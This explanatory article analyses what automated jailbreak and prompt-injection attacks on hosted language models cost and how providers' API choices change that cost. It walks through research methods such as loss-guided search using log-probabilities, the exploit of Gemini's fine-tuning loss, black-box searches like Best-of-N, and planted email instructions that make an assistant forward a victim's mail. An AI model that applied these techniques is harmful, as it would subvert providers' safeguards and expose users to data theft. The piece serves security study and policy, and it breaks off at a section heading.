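# The cost of automated attacks on hosted AI models and what it means for API access policy

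## What is an optimisation-based attack, and what does it need from the provider?

In an optimisation-based attack on a language model, software searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It tries many variants of the input, scores each one and keeps those that score better. People wrote the first attacks on chatbots by hand, and many still do. Unlike a handwritten attack, a software search can be priced. The company that runs the model partly controls that price, because it decides what outsiders may see and how often they may try.

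A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every word-piece, or *token*, that could come next and picking one. Many of the most capable models are *hosted models*, which the provider runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. The provider does not release the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produced. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can download, run and change these *open-weight models*.

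Customers reach a hosted model through an *API*, the interface through which their software sends requests and receives answers. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for programmers who already use a competitor's software, a customer needs little more than an account key and the name of a model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* shows the usual range of models, from GPT-6 Astra for the most demanding work to GPT-6 Luna for cheap, high-volume tasks. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that most APIs charge by the token and limit how many requests an account can send in a given period. Most providers let anyone sign up, so an attacker usually starts as an ordinary paying customer.

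A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its provider forbids, and the attacker is the user. In a *prompt injection*, a third party attacks the user by planting text in material that the model reads, and the model follows that text instead of the user's instructions. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant with access to someone's email. The attacker sends the victim an unsolicited email containing instructions. When the victim asks the assistant to summarise the latest email, the assistant reads those instructions and forwards the victim's correspondence to the attacker.

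A provider can respond to a jailbreak by suspending the attacker's account, but the request that sets off a prompt injection comes from an innocent customer, so suspending that account doesn't stop the attacker. The provider sees the attacker only earlier, if at all, while the attacker's software is still searching for text that works. Unlike a jailbreak, the planted text must also fit into a calendar entry or a comment in a computer program, and it must not lead the model to warn the user. In tests by Labunets and colleagues, Google's Gemini models sometimes warned the user that a comment in the code was trying to override the calculation.

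### The search as an optimisation problem

Until 2023, most working jailbreaks were scenarios that people had thought up to lead the model astray. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attributes them to human ingenuity. Attempts to automate the work had mostly worked poorly, partly because text comes in separate units. Software can darken a pixel very slightly and measure the effect, but it cannot change a word by a similarly small amount.

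The search itself is easy to state. Let *c* be the text that the attacker leaves alone, such as the provider's standing instructions or the victim's request. Let *x* be the text that the attacker controls, and *y* the answer that the attacker wants, made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. The attacker looks for

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x} L(x),\qquad L(x)=-\log p(y\mid c,x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(y_i\mid c,x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

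The attacker looks for the input that makes the wanted answer most probable, out of all the inputs they could write. *L* is the *loss*, a number that grows as the wanted answer becomes less likely. Zou and colleagues used this setup for jailbreaks, and Labunets and colleagues used it for prompt injections. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and only the contents of *c*, *x* and *y* change.

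The terms in the sum are *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Some APIs return them with the answer. In the Google tutorial *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) explains them using a request to classify a restaurant review ("I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot") as positive, negative or neutral. The third column below converts Dong's illustrative figures into ordinary probabilities.

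| Label | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 97.9% |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.8% |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.4% |

A log-probability near zero means near certainty. For a one-token answer, the loss is the log-probability without its minus sign, so the loss on "Neutral" is 0.02 and the loss on "Positive" is 4.82. For a longer answer, the loss is the sum of the losses on each token. If the first token has a probability of 50% and the next one 10%, the losses are 0.69 and 2.30, and their sum, about 3.0, corresponds to the 5% chance of getting both.

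Now suppose the restaurant's owner wants the label "Positive" and may change one word of the review at a time. One change lowers the loss on "Positive" from 4.82 to 3.90, which raises its probability from 0.8% to 2%, but the model still answers "Neutral". An owner who sees only the label can't tell that the change helped and may well discard it. If the log-probabilities are visible too, the owner can see the improvement, keep the change and try changing another word.

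A combination lock shows how much this feedback helps. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so someone who gets no signal until it opens needs about 5,000 tries on average and 10,000 at worst. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit, they can solve the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries for each, or about 22 tries in total on average and 40 at worst. An extra dial makes the search without clicks ten times longer, but adds at most ten tries to the search with clicks.

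A language model's input is like a lock with far more dials and far more digits on each. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, according to Carlini and colleagues, so there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of twenty tokens. The comparison with the lock fails in some respects. Very many of those inputs will work, whereas a lock has one combination. Tokens also affect one another, so the best choice for one position can change when another position changes. And an attacker who sees only the model's answers can still learn more from a hesitant or partial answer than from a flat refusal.

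### Three levels of access

How much feedback the attacker gets depends on the provider. Researchers distinguish *white-box access* (full access to the weights), *grey-box access* (some internal figures, such as loss or log-probabilities) and *black-box access* (the answers only). *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) lists the access available for each model attacked, and the examples in the last column come from that list.

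| Access | What the attacker receives | What a search can do with it | Examples from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights | Compute the exact loss for any answer, and calculate which changes to the input are likely to lower it | Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma |
| Grey-box | Answers plus some internal figures | Score each variant and keep the better ones | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Black-box | Answers only | Judge each attempt by reading what came back | Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

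A provider that keeps its weights private rules out white-box attacks on its own model, although an attacker can still develop an input on an open-weight model and hope for *transfer*, meaning that it also works on the provider's model. The provider can also choose how far to restrict grey-box access by limiting the log-probabilities its API returns, with black-box access at the extreme. Labunets and colleagues list some APIs, such as Cohere's, that return a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary, and others that return none. OpenAI's returned the top twenty. Twenty log-probabilities out of 100,000 are of limited use to an attacker, because the model usually assigns a very low probability to the token the attacker wants, so that token is seldom on the list.

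A model's level of access can also vary by interface. A *fine-tuning interface* lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, and it may report a loss even where the ordinary API returns only answers. Labunets and colleagues used the loss from this kind of interface to attack Gemini.

### How providers came to reveal less

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method from Zou and colleagues that made automated attacks practical, is white-box, meaning that it needs the model's weights to work out which token replacements are worth testing. It produced 99 of 100 forbidden behaviours on Vicuna, an open-weight model. The same inputs also worked on hosted models whose internals the researchers had never had access to. The *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its aim, reached up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only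 2.1% on Claude. The result for GPT-4 alone was lower, at 46%, according to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024).

Hayase's team wanted to avoid transfer, which depends on a good stand-in for the target model and rarely makes the target produce one exact sentence. They ran the search directly against a hosted version of GPT-3.5, using OpenAI's log-probabilities to guide it. The model had to reproduce 574 harmful strings word for word, with a spending limit of one dollar per string. They succeeded on 79.6% of the strings with up to 10 cents each, and on 86.0% with up to 20 cents. These rates slightly overstate the search's contribution, since 161 of the strings came out at the first attempt, before any searching. The whole experiment, a grey-box attack on a commercial model, cost $80, or about 14 cents per string.

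That price already reflected one restriction. Around September 2023, OpenAI had stopped returning log-probabilities for text that the customer supplies, which had been the direct way to get the loss on a chosen answer. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed the loss from other features of the API, at a higher cost. In March 2024, OpenAI blocked most of that method too. Until then, customers could bring particular tokens into the list of reported log-probabilities by artificially raising their odds. After the change, raising a token's odds no longer affected the list.

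Researchers disagree about how much this achieved. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that it made two earlier attacks ineffective, including Hayase's. Hayase's team says the figures were still recoverable as of May 2024, but at a much higher price. The second view seems safer. Carlini and colleagues measured a similar recovery in detail, and their best method needed a quarter of a query per figure with log-probabilities and 3.7 queries without them. That is a serious increase, about fifteenfold, but the attack remains possible for anyone willing to pay.

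The 2024 changes seem to have been aimed mainly at model theft rather than jailbreaks. Carlini's team had shown that a customer could steal part of a model through the same features, copying the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The team told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Those changes also made automated jailbreaks more expensive.

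Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, which prompted Dong's tutorial, but later withdrew them from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply was that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended, but it gave no reason. When LossFunctionary raised the same gap in another Google interface, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, the answer was about simplifying the product and did not mention security.

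The other large providers have similar restrictions. Anthropic ignores requests for log-probabilities made through its compatibility layer and describes the field as "always empty". OpenAI returns them only when the customer switches off reasoning, the working that a model does before it answers. Customers can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return none. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers found that several GPT-5 models also still returned some log-probabilities with reasoning off, though asking for more than one alternative token often produced a server error. Ordinary requests therefore now give grey-box access only to lower-tier and older models.

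Honest developers lose useful information when providers withhold log-probabilities. Dong recommends using them to send doubtful classifications to a human and to accept only answers above a chosen level of confidence. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a low value can also be a sign that the model is making something up. Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describe programs that worked one day and returned errors the next. Carlini and colleagues had expected public demand to make it hard to hide this information completely, and Google's brief reintroduction of it suggests that the demand existed.

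### What an attack costs

A success rate means little unless the budget is also given, as Hayase's two figures for 10 and 20 cents show. The budget has several parts, and a policy that raises one may not affect the others.

*Target calls*, the requests sent to the model under attack, are the easiest part for a provider to count. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses them as its main measure because every black-box attack has to make them, while nobody outside the company knows how much computing a hosted model uses per answer. It separately counts *attacker calls*, which go to a second model that writes or improves the attempts. An attacker can run that second model on private hardware, where the target's provider cannot see or limit it.

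Carlini and colleagues count an attack's tokens, which determine the bill, separately from its duration, which depends on how many queries the provider accepts per minute or hour. An attacker can sometimes trade one for the other by packing more into each request. A cheap attack can still be slow. Finding the width of ada, one of the small OpenAI models, took up to two million queries and cost one dollar, a price that would deter nobody. A rate limit might deter an attacker, because two million queries take 33 hours at a thousand a minute and 23 days at sixty a minute.

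The attacker also risks discovery. Many providers run *safety classifiers*, separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block forbidden ones. In its advice on the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes classifiers for cyber and biology misuse that run while the model is still writing. They can stop an answer or delay it by several seconds, occasionally in legitimate work too. A *flag* is the record that a classifier judged a request or answer forbidden. Flags accumulate, and He and colleagues write that repeated adversarial requests may lead to warnings, restricted access and suspension of the account. A provider can also look for misuse across many requests or accounts together (*batch-level monitoring*). A search is more exposed to this than a single handwritten jailbreak, because it may consist of thousands of slightly different versions of one request. An attacker whose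 account is suspended has to open another.

Finally, an attack takes skill to build, but unlike the other requirements, this work only has to be done once. Labunets's team had to work out, from the outside, how an undocumented Google service calculated its loss. Later attackers need not repeat that because the team published its code, as Zou and colleagues and He and colleagues did with theirs. A *universal jailbreak*, one attack that works for many different forbidden requests, similarly reduces the other requirements, since the search may take thousands of target calls but each later use takes one. When an API changes, some of the skilled work has to be redone because somebody has to find a new route. Hayase's team published one within about five months of OpenAI's September 2023 restriction.

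## How did a free fine-tuning service make prompt injection cheap?

In 2024, Google's ordinary Gemini API returned answers without log-probabilities, so an attacker who changed an input could judge the effect only by reading the answer. Google also ran a free fine-tuning interface for some of the same models, and the interface reported a loss on text that the customer supplied. Labunets and colleagues used it to search for prompt injections against two Gemini models, and each search cost between 2 and 18 cents.

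Developers use fine-tuning to fit a general model to a particular job. For instance, a company that wants its support messages sorted into its own categories uploads several hundred messages, each paired with the right category. For each pair, the service calculates the loss on the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The service reports the losses during training so developers can see whether they are falling. If they aren't, something is wrong with the examples or the settings. According to Google's API changelog, customers could fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Pro from March 2024 and Gemini 1.5 Flash from August 2024.

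### Why the training loss helped an attacker

An honest developer pairs an input with the answer the model should give, but an attacker can pair a document containing a planted instruction with the answer they want the victim to see. The service then reports the loss on that answer, which the attacker can use to guide the search. By submitting many versions of the planted text with the same answer, the attacker can rank them all by loss without ever asking the model to reply.

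In one of the team's examples, the input asked the model to repeat the words "quick brown fox". The reported loss was 16.1 when the supplied answer was correct, 41.7 when its first word was wrong and 75.7 when all of it was wrong. In an attack, the software instead keeps the answer fixed and changes the input to find a version that lowers the loss.

Training would normally spoil these comparisons, because the service would adjust the weights after each example and score the second version with a slightly different model from the first. After enough examples, the model would have learned to give the attacker's answer to almost anything, which wouldn't help against a victim using the standard model. But customers could choose the size of the adjustments, and Labunets's team made them so small that the weights stayed practically the same. To check this, the team ran the same examples with several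 tiny adjustment sizes, and the losses were identical. The attacker therefore ignored the "trained" model and used the losses, which described the standard Gemini model that other people were using.

The signal had a flaw. Google did not document how it calculated the loss, and the reported figure did not quite match the loss that an attacker would want. The team compared it with the average log-probabilities that Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, returned for the model's own answers. In the notation of the previous section, the figures fitted

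$$R(x)\approx K(x)+L(x),$$

where *R* is the reported loss, *L* is the loss on the wanted answer, and *K* is an extra amount that depends only on the input. Labunets and colleagues suggest that the service may have scored the input text as well as the answer. That would explain why even the correct answer in the "quick brown fox" example had a loss of 16 and not one close to zero.

The extra amount, *K*, matters because it changes as the attacker changes the input. Suppose one version has a *K* of 12 and an *L* of 5, and another has a *K* of 10 and an *L* of 6. The second has the lower reported loss, 16 against 17, but the first is the better attack because its *L* is lower. Such mistakes become rarer as the wanted answer gets longer, because *L* grows with every token of the answer and *K* does not. Across ten open-ended questions, the correlation between the reported loss and the log-probabilities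 was nearly perfect for long answers.

Short answers are the harder test, so the team tried three trivia questions, including one about Scooby-Doo's breed. For each question, it made ten slightly different versions at a time and checked where the version with the lowest reported loss stood in the true ranking. That version was usually among the best few, though not always first. This is accurate enough for a search, which makes thousands of comparisons and only needs to choose better than chance most of the time.

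### The experiment

The team took 40 cases from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests published by Meta. In each case, a user asks the model about a document, such as a web page or a piece of code, in which a third party has planted an instruction. Some instructions tell the model to give a false answer about the document, and others tell it to send the user to a fake password-reset page. People had written all of them by hand, using tricks that were already well known. The search software left each instruction unchanged and looked for short text to put before and after it. The added text looks like gibberish to a human reader. The whole injection stayed under 500 characters, short enough for a calendar entry or a code comment.

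The team chose the 40 cases at random after removing those that disguise the instruction in an unusual encoding. Gemini did not follow such instructions at all, so the success rates would have been lower on the full set.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each attack had worked. PurpleLlama supplies a question for the judge to answer about each attack, but the team found many of these questions too lenient. In one case, the planted text tells the model to say that a program's output is 10, and the judge only checks whether the answer contains "10". An answer that warned the user about the planted text would usually contain "10" too, so it would count as a successful attack. The team rewrote the questions so that any mention of a trick, an override or an ambiguity counted as a failed attack. The new questions also corrected some successes that had been marked as failures, such as an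 answer of "one hundred" when the attacker wanted 100.

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so the team scored every case 20 times and averaged the results. It compared the attack with a baseline and a control. The baseline was the handwritten instruction with nothing added. The control ran the same search, with the same number of rounds and the same starting text, but the software received random numbers in place of the losses, so it added and tested text without information about which changes were improvements.

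| Attack success rate | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: handwritten instruction only | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Control: search guided by random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Attack: search guided by the training loss | 65.3% | 82.0% |
| Gain from baseline to control | 16.3 points | 18.8 points |
| Gain from control to attack | 21.5 points | 20.7 points |

The attack more than doubled the success rate on 1.5 Flash and nearly doubled it on 1.0 Pro. The leaked loss added about 21 percentage points on each model, or eight to nine of the 40 cases. That is slightly more than half of the increase, and random changes account for the rest.

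Labunets and colleagues were surprised that a search guided by random numbers worked, and suggest that adding random text may be an effective attack in itself. Two features of the design probably also contributed. In 15 cases the handwritten instruction was ambiguous, so the team gave both searches a plain-language lead-in to start from, which the baseline did not have. Both searches also got credit for the best of their 45 rounds in each case, while the baseline had only one version. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If a text works 30% of the time, and the software scores it 20 times in each of 45 rounds, the best round will show about 54% on average. However, this kind of luck seems to have played a small part here. Lucky scores would have fallen when the team tried the same inputs on another version of 1.0 Pro, but the success rates rose slightly, to 64.5% for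 the control and 87.5% for the attack.

None of this affects the 21-point gain, because the control had the same lead-ins and the same number of rounds as the attack. The progress of the searches also supports the team's explanation. On 1.0 Pro, the attack's success rate climbed steeply over the first rounds, while the control's hardly moved. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because it was measured on 40 cases with one search per case on each model. The team reports margins of about four points either way, but these cover only the variation from scoring the same inputs repeatedly. A different 40 cases could have given a noticeably different figure.

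A provider deciding whether to hide the loss should consider that hiding it would have removed only the last 21 points of the increase. An attacker with no access to the fine-tuning service could still have reached about 44% on 1.5 Flash and 61% on 1.0 Pro by adding random text and keeping whatever worked.

The success rate also varied with the attacker's goal. The password cases succeeded least often, around 10% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 20% on the older 1.0 Pro, and the team infers that Google had trained the models to resist phishing. Misleading the model about a program's output worked 40% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 80% on 1.0 Pro. Every other kind of attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on both models. Those attacks mostly aimed for results like a false summary of a document, which looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the document.

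### Success on other models

Labunets's team also tried the inputs on Gemini models it hadn't used to develop them, and the success rates were high. The control's results suggest a different interpretation of this finding, which press reports treated as one of the most worrying.

| Developed on | Tested on | Baseline | Control | Attack | Gain from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 11.0 points |
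| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% | 10.5 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 0.5 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% | 5.0 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 points |

The inputs also worked on other models, but the control's inputs often worked almost as well. The leaked loss added about 21 points against the model that leaked it and between zero and 11 points against the others. These tests used only five rounds of scoring, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. A leak in one model's fine-tuning service therefore mainly endangers that model.

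The strangest results were on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model in the study. Inputs from the random control succeeded more than 80% of the time, far more often than on the models the software had developed them for. Labunets and colleagues suggest that 2.0 Flash may have been better at following instructions, including planted ones, and they call for closer study. If they are right, an attacker could do nearly as well against this model without the leak.

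Google has since retired all these models: Gemini 1.0 Pro in February 2025, the Gemini 1.5 models in September 2025 and 2.0 Flash in June 2026. It restricted the fine-tuning settings in April 2025, after the team reported the problem, and stopped offering fine-tuning through this API the following month. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how today's Gemini models would fare. In principle, the method could still work on any service that reports a loss on the customer's own text and lets the customer keep the model nearly unchanged. But the team demonstrated it only on Google's service, which the reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference named as the paper's main shortcoming.

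### What each attack cost

Each of the 45 rounds used two training jobs, so a search took 90 jobs. Each job scored 1,000 versions of the planted text, giving 90,000 losses per case. Putting many versions into one job made the search practical, because starting a job took from a few seconds to several minutes. At one minute each, 90,000 separate jobs would have taken two months.

| Per case | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
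|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | 90 | 90 |
| Charge for training | none | none |
| Time per job | about 40 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| Total time | 60 hours | 15 hours |
| Paid queries | 900 | 900 |
| Charge for queries | $0.02 | $0.18 |

The attacker paid only for checking the results. After each round, the software sent the best version to the model 20 times to see how often it worked, for a total of 900 ordinary queries per case. Across all 40 cases, this cost $0.80 on 1.5 Flash and $7.20 on 1.0 Pro. The $8 total is consistent with the team's statement that all its attacks cost less than $10. Each working injection therefore cost about 3 cents on 1.5 Flash and 22 cents on 1.0 Pro. The newer model, 1.5 Flash, was harder to attack but cheaper because Google charged less for its answers.

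These sums seem to leave out what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o's verdicts, since 900 of them could hardly cost 2 cents or less. An attacker could avoid that charge by using an open-weight model as the judge. The sums also leave out the team's labour.

Time limited the attack more than money did. The hours in the table are rough upper limits, because the length of a job depended on how busy Google's servers were. The 40 searches on 1.5 Flash would have taken 100 days if run one after another, but an attacker could run them in parallel. Jobs slowed down when the team ran many at once from one account, but it met no rate limit, and it points out that an attacker could open several accounts. The control needed no training jobs and took about 15 minutes per case. An attacker with a particular target could therefore gain the first 16 to 19 points in that time, but would have to leave the search running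 for 15 or 60 hours to gain the other 21.

The two sets of searches came to 7,200 training jobs and 7.2 million scored examples. The computing was free to the customer, but Google paid for it. Labunets and colleagues say that fine-tuning probably costs a provider more to offer than ordinary answers. Nearly all the work in the attack went through the only free part of the service, and most of it looked like any other customer's training jobs.

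All 80 searches, 40 on each model, cost at most $10 in total. A search took 60 hours and cost 2 cents on one model. On the other, 1.0 Pro, it took 15 hours and cost 18 cents, and the success rate was about 80%. Popular accounts have mixed up these figures. United Nations University's *Hacking Gemini* describes an attack that takes about 60 hours, costs approximately $10 and works up to 80% of the time. BGR's *Hackers Are Now Using AI To Break AI* also puts the cost of an attack at "as low as $10 in compute time", which is 500 times the cost of a 60-hour search.

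BGR makes a similar mistake when it contrasts success rates of up to 82% with less than 30% for traditional attacks. The lower figure is the baseline for 1.5 Flash, but the attack reached 82% on 1.0 Pro, where the handwritten instructions already worked 42.5% of the time. Neither article gives the control's results, so a reader of either would attribute the whole improvement to the leak.

### Google's earlier test

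Google had already tested Gemini 1.5 Flash against automated prompt injection and found it much harder to attack than Labunets and colleagues later did. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google had internal access to the model, sent it 15 million queries, and used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and vary the most successful attempts. The resulting injections disclosed sensitive information in 0 to 9% of trials. Labunets's team presents its own result of 65.3% as contrary to that finding. United Nations University goes further, saying that the study "directly contradicts" Google's report and raises serious questions about companies' assessments of their own security.

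The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because Google was looking for a universal injection, a single text that works whatever the user has been doing, which is harder to find. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, published in January 2025, explains why, using later tests with the same aim. As in the earlier email example, the user asks the assistant to summarize the latest email, which the attacker wrote. In these tests, the user has also mentioned something private earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number, and the attack succeeds only if the assistant sends it to the attacker. The attacker cannot see the conversation, so the same email has to work in any conversation a user might have had.

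The difference is easy to write down. Labunets's software minimised the loss for one known situation *c* and one known answer *y*. A search for a universal injection has to bring down the average over many situations,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}-\log p(y_j\mid c_j,x),$$

where each conversation *c*ⱼ has its own wanted answer *y*ⱼ, containing that user's private details. A change to the text that helps in one conversation may do harm in another, so far fewer changes are worth keeping. And the finished text still has to work on conversations that played no part in the search.

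Labunets's team ran a separate search for each case, and the software had access to the document, the assistant's standing instructions and the user's exact request. Most of the cases also had easier goals than Google's, since it is easier to get an assistant to make a false statement about a document than to send an email containing someone's passport number. The password cases are perhaps the closest to Google's in intended harm, and in those the attack on 1.5 Flash succeeded only about 10% of the time, close to the top of Google's range. With so few cases this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the success rate depends on the kind of harm as well as on whether the attack needs a universal text.

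The two teams' effort was also closer than the difference in their query counts. Labunets and colleagues compare Google's 15 million queries with their own 90 per case, but each of those 90 was a training job that scored 1,000 versions. They therefore scored 90,000 versions per case and 3.6 million across the 40 cases on 1.5 Flash, about a quarter of Google's total.

Both results can be right, because Google found that a single text that works everywhere was rare even with millions of queries, while Labunets's team found that texts made for one known situation were common and cost a few cents. The second finding should worry a provider more if attackers can guess the situation well. Someone who plants a comment in a public program knows its contents and can expect users to ask an assistant to explain it, but would still have to guess the wording of the request and the assistant's standing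 instructions. Someone who emails a stranger knows much less. The team acknowledges that a text developed for one case will not necessarily work in another, and its transfer tests changed the model but not the request. The 65.3% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who has guessed everything correctly, and a real attacker would probably do worse.

Google's later tests make the fine-tuning leak look more serious in one respect. Google describes three automated attacks that it uses to look for universal injections. Two of them use the probability that an attempt will succeed to improve the next attempt. Outsiders would not normally have that probability, but Labunets and colleagues argue that the training loss could have taken its place, which would have let outsiders run similar attacks through the public service. The third attack, adapted from an earlier jailbreaking method called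 Tree of Attacks with Pruning, does not need a leak because it works from the text of the model's answers.

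## What does an attack cost when the attacker sees only the model's answers?

An attacker who can't see the model's loss or log-probabilities can still send a request, read the answer and try again. Published black-box attacks of this kind cost from a few cents to a few hundred dollars in API charges. The range is wide partly because the attacked models had very different defences, and partly because some researchers report the cost of finding an attack and others the cost of using it. Many report only a success rate, without the number of tries.

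### Success within a fixed number of calls

He and colleagues compared eleven published attacks by giving each the same budget of *B* target calls per forbidden request. An attack succeeds on a request if at least one of the first *B* answers fulfils it. For *n* requests, the attack success rate within the budget is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le b\le B} g_{i,b},$$

where *g* is 1 if a judge model decides that attempt *b* on request *i* produced the forbidden answer, and 0 otherwise. The rate can only rise as *B* grows, since a later failure never cancels an earlier success.

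The ranking of two of the attacks, Tree of Attacks with Pruning and Best-of-N, reverses as the budget grows. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a second model rewrites the request after reading the target's earlier answers. Best-of-N sends random variations of the request without using a second model. He and colleagues tried both with 200 forbidden requests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

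| Target calls per request | Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

A researcher who stopped after five calls would find the first attack stronger than Best-of-N, but after 100 calls the ranking would be reversed. A provider that cut an attacker from 100 calls to five would more than halve the success of Best-of-N but reduce the success of the first attack by only about a third.

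Which attack succeeds more often also depends on the target model. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N did far better than the attack that uses a second model when the target was the larger of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models (71.0% against 22.5%), but far worse when it was GPT-4o (54.5% against 85.0%). The gpt-oss models refuse in very uniform language, which He and colleagues think hindered another attack that learns from the target's answers. The same may have happened here, because a second model can learn little from such similar refusals.

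Extrapolating from a small budget to a large one with a single success rate exaggerates what additional calls achieve, because some requests are much harder than others and the easy ones are broken first. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *B* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*B*. Best-of-N's 43.5% success rate within five calls would mean a *p* of about 11%, and 100 such attempts would break practically every request. In fact, eight of the 200 requests remained unbroken.

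He and his colleagues then built an attack from cheap parts of the others. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 calls to that model, and needed about seven calls to a second model per request. An ordinary customer can make 20 calls in an afternoon, so a limit on the number of calls would have to be very tight to stop this attack.

Newer models resist the simplest attacks. In He and colleagues' comparison, a set of eight fixed templates that anyone can copy and fill in succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across five models from 2024 and 2025. But AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested frontier models with about 50,000 attempts each and found that fixed templates of this sort worked at most 0.2% of the time. Nearly all the successes came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the request after a refusal, usually within one or two rewrites. Copying an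 old jailbreak therefore rarely works against the best models, but an attacker who can adapt still doesn't need many calls.

The time an attack takes also depends on the subject of the request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak it on other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. An attack's success rate on a general collection of forbidden requests is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on the requests that providers worry about most.

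### Paying once to find an attack

A budget per request also doesn't account for attacks that get cheaper with reuse. In *AUTORISE* (2026), Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri of Microsoft had an AI coding agent write attack software, test it and revise it based on the results. They did this once against four moderately defended models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, and once against two better defended models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini.

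| | Moderately defended models | Better defended models |
|---|---|---|
| Test rounds | 36 | 150 |
| API charges | $41.07 | $74.78 |
| Jailbreaks found | 579 | 258 |
| Charge per jailbreak | 7 cents | 29 cents |

Stronger defences made each jailbreak about four times as expensive, but 29 cents is still too little to deter attackers. The two runs together cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours. That time nearly equals 186 five-minute test rounds, so it seems to exclude the time the agent spent thinking between rounds. More than half of the money went on three judge models that scored every answer, and an attacker who needed less proof that a jailbreak had worked could save much of that.

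Gautam and colleagues kept the best 200 prompts from each run. Trying a set on another model costs $1 to $3, because the expensive search for prompts is already done. The second set worked 44.5% of the time on Grok 4 and 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, neither of which the agent had attacked during its search. At $1 to $3 for the set, the 17 successes on GPT-5.2 cost 6 to 18 cents each.

For those cents, an attacker gets some forbidden answers but has little control over which ones. Someone who needs one particular answer from GPT-5.2 will find that most of the prompts fail. Even a prompt that works once may fail the next time. When the team replayed prompts on GPT-5.4, only about 29% worked again. A low success rate therefore does little to stop someone who wants to embarrass a provider with any harmful output. It is a better defence against someone following a long technical procedure, who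 needs many correct answers in a row.

### What Constitutional Classifiers protect

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes safety classifiers that Anthropic designed with long technical procedures in mind. The company trains them on examples that a separate model generates from a written list of rules. The chemical-weapons rules, for instance, allow an explanation of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimates after every token whether the whole answer will be harmful, and can stop it midway.

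The aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert building a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to the vast majority of their questions, and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of little use to them.

In automated tests, a version of the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not in its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing needed per answer by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

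### A search guided by one bit

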